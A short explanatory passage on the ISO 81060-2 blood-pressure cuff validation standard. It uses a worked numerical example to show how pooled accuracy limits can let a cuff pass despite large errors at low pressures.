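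ISO 81060-2, the international standard for testing automatic blood-pressure cuffs, also sets requirements for ranges, but they are weaker. A standard test compares the cuff with a reference in at least 85 people, with three pairs of readings each. At least 5% of the reference systolic pressures must be 100 mmHg or lower, at least 20% must be 140 or higher, and at least 5% must be 160 or higher. The accuracy limits apply to all 255 pairs together. The average error can't exceed 5 mmHg, and the standard deviation of the errors can't exceed 8 mmHg.

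Five percent of 255 is only about 13 readings. Suppose a cuff reads 20 mmHg too high in all 13 and is right on average in the other 242, with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg in both groups. Its overall average error is 1 mmHg and its overall standard deviation is 7.4 mmHg, so it meets both limits, although it could make a patient in shock appear to have nearly normal pressure. The cuff would fail if each pressure range had its own limit, applied to a confidence bound.
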